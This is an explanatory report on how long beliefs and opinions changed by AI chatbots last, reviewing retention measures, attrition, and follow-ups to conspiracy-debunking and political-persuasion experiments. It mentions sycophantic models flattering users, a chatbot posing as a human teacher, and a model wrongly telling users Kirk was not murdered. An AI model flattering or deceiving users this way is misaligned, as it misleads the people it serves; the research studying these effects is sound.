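# How long beliefs and decisions shaped by AI chatbots last, and what remains after the model is fixed

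## What does it mean for a chatbot's influence to last?

The durability of a chatbot's influence is how much of a conversation's effect on a person remains days, weeks or months later. That effect may be a new belief, a firmer conviction or a decision. Researchers have long studied the durability of influence from news articles and campaign messages, but chatbots add a complication because the company that runs one can change its behaviour for every user at once. If a model misleads or flatters people, the company can fix it, which here means making any change that stops the faulty behaviour, such as rolling the model back, patching it or replacing it. A fix can be quick. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that rolling back an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, took around 24 hours.

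Fixing a model does not change the beliefs people already formed by talking to it.

How much a chatbot's influence matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a faulty chatbot convinces a thousand people a day of something false, and the fix arrives three days later than it could have. The delay misleads three thousand more people. If the belief wears off within a week, few people will still hold it soon after the fix. If it lasts a year, those three thousand people will each be wrong for a year. Lasting effects therefore make a fast fix more valuable but also less sufficient, because the people misled before the fix still hold the false belief.

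### Measuring the effect of one conversation

To measure a conversation's effect, researchers randomly assign people to have the conversation (the treated group) or do something else (the control group), so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Comparing people's views before and after the conversation isn't enough, because views drift anyway and just thinking about a topic for ten minutes can change them.

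Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a fairly complete version of this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a persuader or to a control chat with ChatGPT about something non-political. Afterwards they rated the stance again. The immediate effect is the difference between treated and control participants at this point, measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the scale.

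To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers need a follow-up, which is a later survey of the same participants with no further treatment in between. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one after five to ten months, but few others have done anything similar. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, nearly all experiments up to then had measured persuasion only immediately after exposure.

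The meaning of "effect" depends on what the control group does. Comparison with a non-political chat removes any change caused by chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism and asked their control group to record their own views aloud, without an AI. That comparison also removes the effect of putting one's views into words, which a control chat about holidays or cooking would leave in.

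A control group also accounts for ratings that would have fallen anyway. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, participants began with an average rating of 80.7 for their focal belief, the one the conversation was about. In a group with ratings that high, some people have given a higher number than they would on another day, and their next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody talks to them. This is called regression to the mean, and without a control group it looks exactly like successful persuasion. Since it happens in both groups, subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes it.

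Participants in these experiments have only one conversation, whereas real users may have talked to the faulty model for weeks and will go on talking to the repaired one. Allcott and Rogers, in *How Long Do Treatment Effects Last?*, handled a similar problem in two field experiments on saving energy, with 155,000 households. Some households never received the programme, some kept receiving it, and some received it until the researchers stopped it. The "stopped" households can be compared with the "never" households to measure what persists, and with the "kept" households to measure what continued exposure adds. A company that fixes a chatbot moves all its users into the "stopped" group on the same day, which leaves no randomly chosen group to compare them with.

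### Retention

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still present at a later measurement. Decay is the loss. Here is an invented example, with average ratings on the 0 to 100 scale:

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The immediate effect is 10 pp, the effect after a month is 4 pp, and retention is 40%. In symbols, with $\bar{Y}$ for a group's average rating and $t$ for the time since the conversation:

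$$\text{retention}(t)=\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treated}}(t)-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}(t)}{\bar{Y}_{\text{treated}}(0)-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}(0)}$$

Coppock (2017) used this ratio for ordinary political messages in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) applies it to conversations with an AI and calls it the "retention ratio".

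The control group enters this calculation twice. Someone who looked only at the treated group would see a rise of 11 points shrink to 6, and would report that 55% of it had lasted. The effect shrank by 6 pp, 5 because the treated group's ratings fell and 1 because the control group's drifted upwards without treatment. As *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out, a difference can shrink without treated people going back to their old views, since untreated people may have caught up with them.

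Measured retention varies a good deal with the kind of belief. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites an experiment in which a reduction in conspiracy beliefs had not significantly diminished after two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the change in political opinions remained after one month.

Any such percentage is uncertain, and researchers usually express this with a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. Suppose the 4 pp in the example has an interval from 1 to 7 pp. Even if the immediate effect were exactly 10 pp, retention could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The immediate effect is uncertain too. Coppock accounts for this by bootstrapping, which means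 repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the actual participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the ratio for each sample to see how much it varies.

Durability is hard to study when a conversation had only a slight immediate effect, because retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one. If the immediate effect is about 1 percentage point but might be 0.2, a later effect of 0.5 points could be a retention of 50% or 250%.

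An effect that is no longer statistically significant may still persist. Suppose a follow-up finds an effect of 4 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 9. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not significant, but it also includes 90% retention if the initial effect was 10 points. The study was too small to establish whether the effect lasted. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say researchers should name a margin small enough not to matter, and show that the difference lies inside it, before declaring two groups equal.

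### What the average hides

A retention of 40% is a group average, and it fits two quite different situations. If a chatbot moved each of a hundred people by 10 percentage points, each person may have kept 4 of those points, or forty people may have kept all 10 while the other sixty went back to where they started.

Coppock gives a more extreme case in which half of the sample responds immediately and then loses the effect entirely, while the other half shows no effect at first but responds later. The ratio is 100%, even though no one retained an initial effect.

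No experiment of this kind can directly separate these cases, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the conversation. The spread of the ratings provides only weak evidence. If the ratings started with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, forty people keeping everything and sixty keeping nothing would typically raise it to about 25.5, an increase few studies could detect.

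A slight lasting shift in everyone's beliefs may never change what anyone does. But if a minority of users keep the full effect, they are still as misled as they were on the day they used the chatbot, and any later correction should be aimed at reaching them.

### People who don't come back

Attrition is the loss of participants who do not return for the follow-up. If they drop out at random, the study only loses precision. But if the conversation itself influences who returns, attrition can also bias the results. For example, people who found the chatbot pushy and were not convinced by it might ignore the second invitation. The treated participants who return would then be the more convinced ones, and the effect would seem to last longer than it does.

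Dropout rates differ between groups, even within a single session. In *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of participants in the full dialogue left early, compared with 2.4% in the control group and 0.8% of those who read one AI message. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, 3 dropped out of a dialogue on an irrelevant topic, and none dropped out of a group that read a list of information.

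There are several partial remedies. The simplest is to recalculate the immediate effect using only those who came back, as both Coppock and Hackenburg and colleagues did, so that both numbers in the ratio come from the same people. Coppock notes that the result then holds only for "always-reporters", people who would have answered the second survey whichever group they were assigned to. Another is to give less weight to the kinds of people who are over-represented among those who came back.

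*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* keeps dropouts in the analysis and assumes the treatment had no effect on them, setting their final rating equal to their first. In a follow-up months later, the same assumption would mean that everyone who dropped out had reverted completely, which is pessimistic but gives a useful lower estimate. The paper also calculates Lee bounds. If 90% of the control group and 80% of the treated group return, the analyst removes a ninth of the returning control participants so that the return rates match. The effect is calculated twice, once without the control participants with the highest ratings and once without those with the lowest. The true effect on people who would have returned either way should lie between the two results, provided the treatment doesn't make some people leave and others stay. If both results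 are above zero, dropout alone is unlikely to have created the effect.

### Four things that can outlast a conversation

So far, "the effect" has meant a rating of a belief, since most experiments measure that. But someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about a conflict with her manager may come away with more than a new belief, such as that he wants her gone. She may also be more certain of it than her evidence allows, start running every email past the chatbot, or have already sent a resignation letter. The belief, the confidence, the habit and the action can each last without the others. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue for the same kind of separation, because the effects of an interaction with AI can fade at different speeds or even move in opposite directions.

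Surveys need a separate question about confidence, since a rating of agreement tends to blend what someone thinks with how sure they are of it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the two can change separately. In the model, a rational person receives examples drawn from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, instead of from the world as it is. Even if every example is accurate, she grows surer of a wrong hypothesis and gets no closer to the right one.

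*Persistence* (Frey and Rogers, 2014) describes four ways the effects of an intervention can outlive it: habit, changes in how people think, changes in how much money or effort later choices take, and reinforcement from their surroundings. Someone in the habit of asking a chatbot will use the repaired model, which may correct the error she got from the old one, but she will also use the next faulty version.

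For acts, the right measure is whether the person can reverse them, and how quickly, rather than retention. If a user resigns in anger, her anger can disappear within a week, but the job is still gone, and getting it back is much harder than keeping it would have been (this is the "later choices" route of Frey and Rogers). In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, and they likewise treat distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements and distorted actions as separate harms. They describe users who sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it afterwards, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

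### Persuasion and validation

The woman in the example may have suspected her manager all along, in which case the chatbot agreed with her rather than persuading her. The teaching material for Oxford University Press's *Persuasion and Social Influence* distinguishes communication that changes a response from communication that reinforces one by deepening people's commitment to attitudes they already hold. Here, persuasion has the narrower meaning of moving someone towards a new view, while validation means affirming something the person already believes, wants or has done.

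A sycophantic model tends to agree with, praise or affirm its user whether or not this is warranted, so one would mostly expect validation from it. To isolate the effect of validation, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives and takes no side. Comparing the affirming AI only with an argumentative one would mix up the effect of agreement with the effect of pushback. Frantzi and colleagues point out that a model's manner can also differ from its position. It may warmly praise a user's insight while arguing for the opposite conclusion, which is still persuasion even though it is flattering.

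The standard design suits persuasion much better than validation. Someone who already rates a belief at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points, so the immediate effect of validation will often be small on this scale, which makes estimates of retention unstable. Complete decay after persuasion returns people to the view they held before, but after validation it returns them to the belief they brought to the conversation, which may be false.

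Validation can even have an effect without changing anyone's view, by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Suppose people who have just quarrelled with a friend rate themselves 80 out of 100 for being in the right, and that without a chatbot their rating would fall to 70 over the next month. A chatbot that tells them they were right may keep them at 80. Its immediate effect is then zero, and its effect after a month is 10 points. Retention, the later effect divided by the immediate one, is undefined because the immediate effect is zero.

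## Did the drop in conspiracy beliefs after talking to an AI really last?

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's influence can last comes from persuasion, where the immediate effect is large enough to track over time. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reported that a conversation of about eight minutes lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 20%, and that the drop was still there two months later. The result drew a lot of attention because many psychologists had thought it nearly impossible to change such beliefs with evidence. In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the data, and the authors corrected them.

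### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

The paper combines two experiments, Study 1 and Study 2. In both, American adults from an online survey panel described a conspiracy theory they found credible, in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People stayed in the analysis only if they had described a genuine conspiracy theory, had not rated it below the midpoint, and agreed that the summary was accurate. (The 2026 correction partly concerns how the authors applied rules like these.)

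The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with an AI model. The other 40% talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. For the first group, the researchers gave the model each person's rating and reasons and instructed it to talk them out of the belief. The model could therefore respond to the evidence each person had mentioned, whereas someone writing a leaflet about the Kennedy assassination has to guess what readers find convincing. After three rounds of messages, everyone rated the sentence again. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

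| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the treated group, relative to its starting belief | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Immediate effect | 16.8 pp | 12.3 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 pp | 10.1 to 14.7 pp |
| Follow-ups | ten days, two months | none |

These figures come from the 2024 manuscript and predate the correction.

The 20% figure is the relative fall in the average belief rating, not the share of participants who gave up their theory. In Study 1, the average among people the model argued with fell from about 84 to about 66, which lies between "uncertain" (50) and "probably true" (75). About 27% of them finished below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three quarters still considered their theory at least as likely as not, so the question is whether a partial loss of confidence lasted.

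Costello and colleagues ran Study 2 because of a possible flaw in Study 1. Participants in Study 1 had rated 15 famous conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the list might have led some of them to claim a belief they barely held. Study 2 left out the list and found a somewhat smaller effect. But the researchers never recontacted its participants, so their evidence that the effect lasted comes only from Study 1.

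A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the model's conversations to be true and the other misleading. The study therefore measures how long the effects of mostly accurate persuasion last. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model can also raise conspiracy beliefs when instructed to.

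### Ten days and two months later

The researchers asked the Study 1 participants for the same ratings ten days and two months after the conversation. They count 631 people at ten days and 529 at two months. A total of 565 people came back at two months, but the researchers left out the 36 who had not answered at ten days.

Among treated participants, the average belief rating at two months differed from the one right after the conversation by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3). Even a rise of 2.3 points would reverse only about 14% of the immediate effect.

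But an unchanged average in the treated group means 100% retention only if the control group's average didn't change either, and there is some reason to expect that it fell. Members of the control group were included in the analysis only if their first rating was high, and they gave their second in the same half-hour session, when they could easily remember the first. Two months later most of them probably couldn't, which leaves more room for regression to the mean. If the control group's average had fallen by 3 points in that time while the treated group's stayed the same, the effect would have shrunk from 16.8 to 13.8 points, a retention of 82%.

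The results for the other theories do subtract the change in the control group. Costello and colleagues measured belief in whichever of 15 famous theories each participant had believed at the start, leaving out the one under discussion. Right after the conversation, average belief in those theories had fallen by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group had chatted about pets and firefighters, so its drop is probably regression to the mean. The difference between the groups was about 6.1 points right after the conversation and 5.3 at two months. Roughly 88% of the effect therefore remained, but the interval around the later figure, from 2.3 to 8.4 points, is consistent with anything from under 40% retention to no decay.

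This spillover is also some evidence that people really changed their minds. Someone who only wanted to be polite to the model or please the researchers would have had little reason to lower their ratings of theories they hadn't discussed, and even less reason to keep them lower two months later.

About 16% of the sample was missing at ten days and 32% at two months, with nearly the same rates in both groups. The treated participants who returned had started out with about the same beliefs as those who didn't. That is reassuring, but people whom the model had annoyed rather than persuaded may still have been less likely to return.

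To test how much dropout could matter, the researchers assumed that everyone missing had gone back to their original rating. The effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three quarters of the immediate one. But they put the missing share at 14%, which is close to the dropout at ten days and less than half the 32% at two months. If all of that 32% had gone back to their original ratings, and those who returned for the follow-up had kept their full change, about 68% of the effect would remain. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the effect lasted better over two months than the changes in political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did over one.

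### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern, which alerts readers to possible problems in a paper while the journal is still evaluating them. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had learned of reporting inconsistencies and of problems in the public dataset that made some published values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the analysis code had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors reported this to *Science* themselves and sent a new analysis of the raw data, whose results they said matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help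 debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

The inconsistency shows up in the manuscript's follow-up numbers, which imply two different starting sample sizes for what should be the same study. If 631 people remained after a dropout of 15.6%, the sample began with about 748 people. If 529 remained after a dropout of 31.7%, it began with about 774.

On 29 September 2026 Costello and colleagues added correction files to the paper's public data record. The corrected samples are 748 people for Study 1, down from 774, and 1,346 for Study 2, down from 1,553. Across both studies, 2,044 people have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The summary in the record still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later. The exact corrected estimates are in a separate package of code and results, not in the record itself. As of early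 October 2026 there is no sign of a formal correction notice in *Science*. One may well follow, because the record mentions corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials.

The correction probably doesn't change the answer about durability much. Most of the lost records belong to Study 2, which had no follow-up, and Study 1 shrank by only 26 people. Even in the implausible case that all 26 were treated participants whose belief fell from 100 to 0, removing them would still leave an immediate effect of about 12 points. This check is rough, because a net loss of 26 could mean that a larger number of people moved in and out of the sample. The correction also keeps the original restrictions on who counts in the follow-ups, so it doesn't settle the questions about attrition.

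### Replications of the immediate drop

The immediate effect has held up well in later experiments. *Just the Facts* tested eight variants of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. The factual argument did matter, which may also help explain why the effect lasted. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, tested whether it matters that the messenger is an AI. It doesn't seem to, since beliefs changed whether participants thought their partner was a machine or a human, as Dolan (2025) explains in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

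ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* tested a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic theory. Their belief fell relative to two control groups, and those who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues extended the method to false beliefs about stolen elections.

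Because the original authors took part in several of these experiments, a replication by someone else is stronger evidence than another of their own. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The article gives no effect sizes and mentions no follow-up.

Other replications had no control group, so they deserve less weight. In a supplementary sample of 101 people from a different survey company, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 11 points. All of these people talked to the debunking model, so some of the drop may be regression to the mean. Costello and colleagues also opened a public website where anyone could argue with the model, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the ratings visitors left there. About 61% became less certain of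 their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 both before and after the conversation.

Website visitors chose to come, and they were unusually educated and mostly Democrats, so these percentages are a poor guide to the general public. They do show that an average drop can include many people whose beliefs didn't change at all. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the model caused 17% to become more certain.

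The replications add much less evidence about how long the effect lasts. ADL's website describes the reduction it found as durable, but the study's abstract gives no follow-up figure. A dozen successful replications of the immediate effect would make it more certain that people change their minds during the conversation, but would not show whether the change lasts for months.

### The Trump and Kirk follow-ups

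*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* did include later surveys. The research team, which included all three original authors, ran debunking conversations in the days after two American shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, had far fewer facts to use than in a conversation about the moon landing. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on advising caution. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, it wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, though excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results.

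Participants' belief in their own theories fell by 7.0 points more than in the control chat after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. These effects are about half the size of those in the 2024 paper, but the results aren't directly comparable because the 2024 study admitted only people at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. The newer experiments also counted "maybe" believers, whose average rating in the Trump study was around 48, so they had less belief to lose.

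In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about different events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers asked their earlier participants about this second incident. Participants who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). The result was similar for expecting the truth to stay hidden from most people. Of the 462 believers in the first experiment, 270 returned, at nearly equal rates across the groups. The researchers also found no significant difference in how strongly returners and non-returners had reacted to the original conversation. Comparing those reactions is a better check for biased attrition than comparing starting beliefs,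 as the 2024 paper did.

The Kirk follow-up, about one month later, was less encouraging. A man had attacked a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan in the meantime, and the debunking conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack (a difference of −0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). Treated participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups control world events, but that result was only just significant. After the researchers reweighted the data for attrition, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. The Kirk analyses are somewhat more trustworthy than the Trump ones because the team registered them in advance.

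Neither follow-up measured retention, because neither asked again about the original theory. Someone could have kept all of their new doubt about a plot to kill Kirk and still suspected a cover-up at the church, so the lack of an effect in the Kirk follow-up isn't evidence of decay. The Trump result is likewise only indirect evidence of persistence, although it would be strange for a conversation to affect how people saw the second gunman if they had forgotten what it taught them about the first.

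The researchers ran a second preregistered analysis of the Kirk data. Among people who began with the same belief, those who had moved further during the first session believed slightly less in other theories a month later. About 12% of the original change carried over to beliefs about the church attack, and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs. These percentages measure how far a change in one belief spread to others, not how much of the original change lasted. They also aren't causal estimates, because the researchers randomized who had the conversation, not how much each person's mind changed. The researchers call this evidence merely suggestive.

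### Sutton's objection

According to one influential account, people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, such as certainty or control over their surroundings. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, who helped develop this account, objects that these needs remain after the conversation. For example, a man might believe that a secret group planned the pandemic, partly because a planned disaster frightens him less than a random one. The model shows him that a document he relied on is a forgery, and he lowers his belief rating from 90 to 65. But he is still frightened, and if fear sustained his belief, he might drift back to it or find another theory that comforts him just as well.

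Costello and colleagues anticipated this argument. They reply that many believers have never seen counterevidence good enough to answer their own reasons. GPT-4 Turbo classified its own conversations, and nobody systematically checked the results. By its count, it made extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of the conversations and paid little attention to psychological needs. If needs mattered most, this approach should have failed, or its effect should have worn off quickly. They accept that their results don't entirely rule out a role for needs, but they doubt that needs are the main cause.

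They also point out that the conversation worked even on people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The effect in that group was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. This seems to support Sutton about as much as it supports them, because the effect is less than half the size of the overall one, as one would expect if some of these people need their theory for reasons that evidence doesn't address. The paper also has no scale for control or certainty, so there's no way to tell whether the needs of those who changed their minds had changed too.

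People don't seem to have replaced the theory they discussed with another one. Belief in the other famous theories on the list also fell after the conversation and was still lower two months later. People could have adopted a newer theory that wasn't on the list. The Trump and Kirk follow-ups come close to testing that, because they asked about events that happened after people talked to the model. Treated participants were less suspicious of the second Trump incident than the control group. For the church attack, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 2 points more suspicion than in the control group.

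A slow return to the old theory is harder to rule out. None of these experiments followed people for more than two months, and the participants were mostly paid survey-takers who may not have thought about their theory before the follow-up. Costello and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would work on people who go to conspiracy groups or events. Those people would be back among fellow believers within the week, who would have answers ready for whatever the chatbot had said.

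## How quickly do political opinions changed by a chatbot return to where they were?

Changes in political opinion fade faster than the changes in conspiracy belief appeared to in the 2024 experiment. In three experiments, between a quarter and just over half of the effect remained about a month after a chatbot had argued politics with people. In a fourth, about 14% remained after five to ten months.

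### After about a month

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. A month later, the researchers resurveyed participants from the first of their three studies. Participants' first conversation with GPT-4o retained 36% of its immediate effect, and their second retained 42%.

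In conversation, GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word written message did, a reported advantage of 41%. This implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. About 4 of those 10 points remained after a month.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested a single issue: whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge state residents. In December 2024 they recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher, and the control group watched an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher both argued for the lower tuition. In half of the chats Claude claimed to be a human teacher,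 which made no detectable difference immediately or later.

Five weeks later, 3,412 people answered the same three questions about immigrants and college costs, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot had initially raised the average answer by 0.363 points, and 0.206 points (57%) of that increase remained. On a scale of 0 to 100, the effect fell from about 9 points to about 5.

The share of the effect that remained is lower when measured by counting supporters. Right after the chat, support for the tuition policy was 15.5 points higher in the chatbot group than in the control group. After five weeks the gap was 6.9 points, so 45% of the effect remained. (The paper's main text gives rougher figures of 13 and 5 points for the same question, which would be 38%.) The share remaining was 37% for the question of whether the government should help these students pay for college.

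A count of supporters can easily shrink faster than an average. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" during the chat and later slips back to "neither" has kept half of the change on the scale but no longer counts as a supporter. Chance could also explain the gap between 57% and 45%. Even if the immediate effect on the average answer were known exactly, uncertainty in the later effect would still leave a range of 39% to 74% for retention.

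About 35% of the chatbot group did not return for the follow-up, against 32% of the control group. If everyone missing from the chatbot group had fully reverted to their old opinion, the share of the average opinion change that remained would fall from 57% to about 37%.

### What "a third of the effect" means in the Trump and Harris experiment

Presidential candidates are a harder test than tuition fees because most voters have already heard a lot about them. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people before the 2024 American election to place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then randomly assigned each person to three rounds of conversation with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. No group had a neutral conversation, so the effect is the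 difference between these two groups.

*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, describes an experiment with over 2,300 participants. The immediate shifts were small. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about 2.3 points towards her. More than a month later, 84% of participants returned to the study.

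Lin and colleagues conclude that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted, and others have repeated the figure. They got it by fitting a line relating how far each person moved during the session to how far that person was from their starting point a month later, rather than by comparing the two groups at the follow-up. The slope was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), meaning that someone who moved 10 points further than another person during the conversation was on average still 3.4 points further along at the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had reverted completely, the slope fell to 0.25.

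Comparing the randomly assigned groups instead gives a retention of 26%, and the remaining effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues prefer the slope because a small effect that has shrunk further is hard to detect by comparing groups. In their simulations, the group comparison found a significant effect at follow-up 41% of the time, while the slope was significant 85% of the time.

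The slope is more precise, but it counts all of a person's movement during the session, whatever caused it. A Harris voter might drift towards Trump partly because the model argued well and partly because writing out her own reasons made her doubt them. That doubt could last too, which would make the model's effect look more persistent than it is. Random errors in people's ratings have the opposite effect and make persistence look weaker than it is. The simulations don't help much with this, because they assume that the conversation caused all of the movement.

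The two methods give very different results for voting intentions. The slopes suggest that 50% of the change in people's intention to vote for Harris persisted, and 63% of the change for Trump. In the group comparison, the effect on voting for Harris barely decayed, from 3.06 points immediately to 2.97 at the follow-up, while the effect on voting for Trump almost disappeared, from 2.22 points to 0.04. This difference between the candidates is more likely to be noise than a real effect, since it would be odd if arguments for one lasted perfectly and arguments for the other vanished. The experiment is consistent with a retention of a quarter to a third, but also with much more or much less.

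### After five to ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues waited far longer than anyone else before measuring opinions again. In the first three studies of their comparison between AI and human persuaders, participants discussed British policy stances in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to champion debaters and professional canvassers.

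Immediately after talking to an AI model, 48% of the participants who had opposed a stance supported it. With human persuaders, the share was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group of persuaders.

In September 2026 the researchers invited back everyone from the three studies on opinions, and 2,782 people rated their stances again on the same three questions per issue. The median delay was ten months for the first two studies and five months for the third.

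AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is too small to tell apart from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 14% of the AI effect and 5% of the human effect remained.

These results don't show that human persuasion wears off faster. If the human persuaders had also retained 14% of their effect, about 1 point would have been left, which is well inside the interval. Both sets of results are compatible with retention of up to about 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

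In absolute terms, AI's remaining effect was still larger than that of human persuaders, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The interval for this gap is narrower than the interval for either effect alone because the studies included relatively few control conversations (only 1,547 of 11,543 in the first two studies). The studies therefore measured the difference between AI and human persuaders more precisely than they measured how much of AI's influence remained.

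### Who came back

About 69% of the 4,055 participants in the first three studies returned. That is a high rate after so long, but the later opinions of nearly a third are unknown.

Several facts make serious bias from dropout less likely. The 12.9 and 1.9 points both come from the people who returned. In the full sample, ordinary members of the public had an effect of 4.7 points and AI's effect was 8.2 points larger, for a total of 12.9. AI was therefore about as persuasive among the people who returned as in the full sample. Return rates were also similar after conversations with AI and with humans. AI's lead over humans remained when the researchers reweighted the data and when they calculated bounds for the possible effect of dropout.

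Those last checks concern AI's lead over human persuaders, not the 1.9 points over the control group. As a rough calculation, if everyone who didn't return had lost the whole effect, the average would fall from 1.9 points to about 1.3, or 10% of the immediate effect.

The design gives some protection against bias from dropout. Participants had about four conversations each on average, so one person could talk to an AI about one issue, to a debater about another, and to the non-political control model in a third session. When such a person doesn't return, the follow-up loses both treated and control conversations. Repeat participation also has a drawback, because some people discussed the same issue in more than one study. If a later study tried to persuade people on an issue for which they had first been controls, the control group would include some persuaded people, and the lasting effect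 would look smaller than it was.

Unlike the original studies, the follow-up was not registered in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues did reuse the registered statistical model and changed only the outcome, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis. The lower limit of the result is only 0.4 points, so the finding still needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

### The follow-ups side by side

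| Conversation | People at follow-up | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | not given here | 1 month | about 10 pp | about 4 pp | 36% and 42% |
| Claude on immigrants' tuition, average answer | 3,412 in all groups | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
| Claude on immigrants' tuition, share in support | 3,412 in all groups | 5 weeks | 15.5 pp | 6.9 pp | 45% |
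| Teacher's video on immigrants' tuition, average answer | 3,412 in all groups | 5 weeks | 0.349 scale points | 0.196 scale points | 56% |
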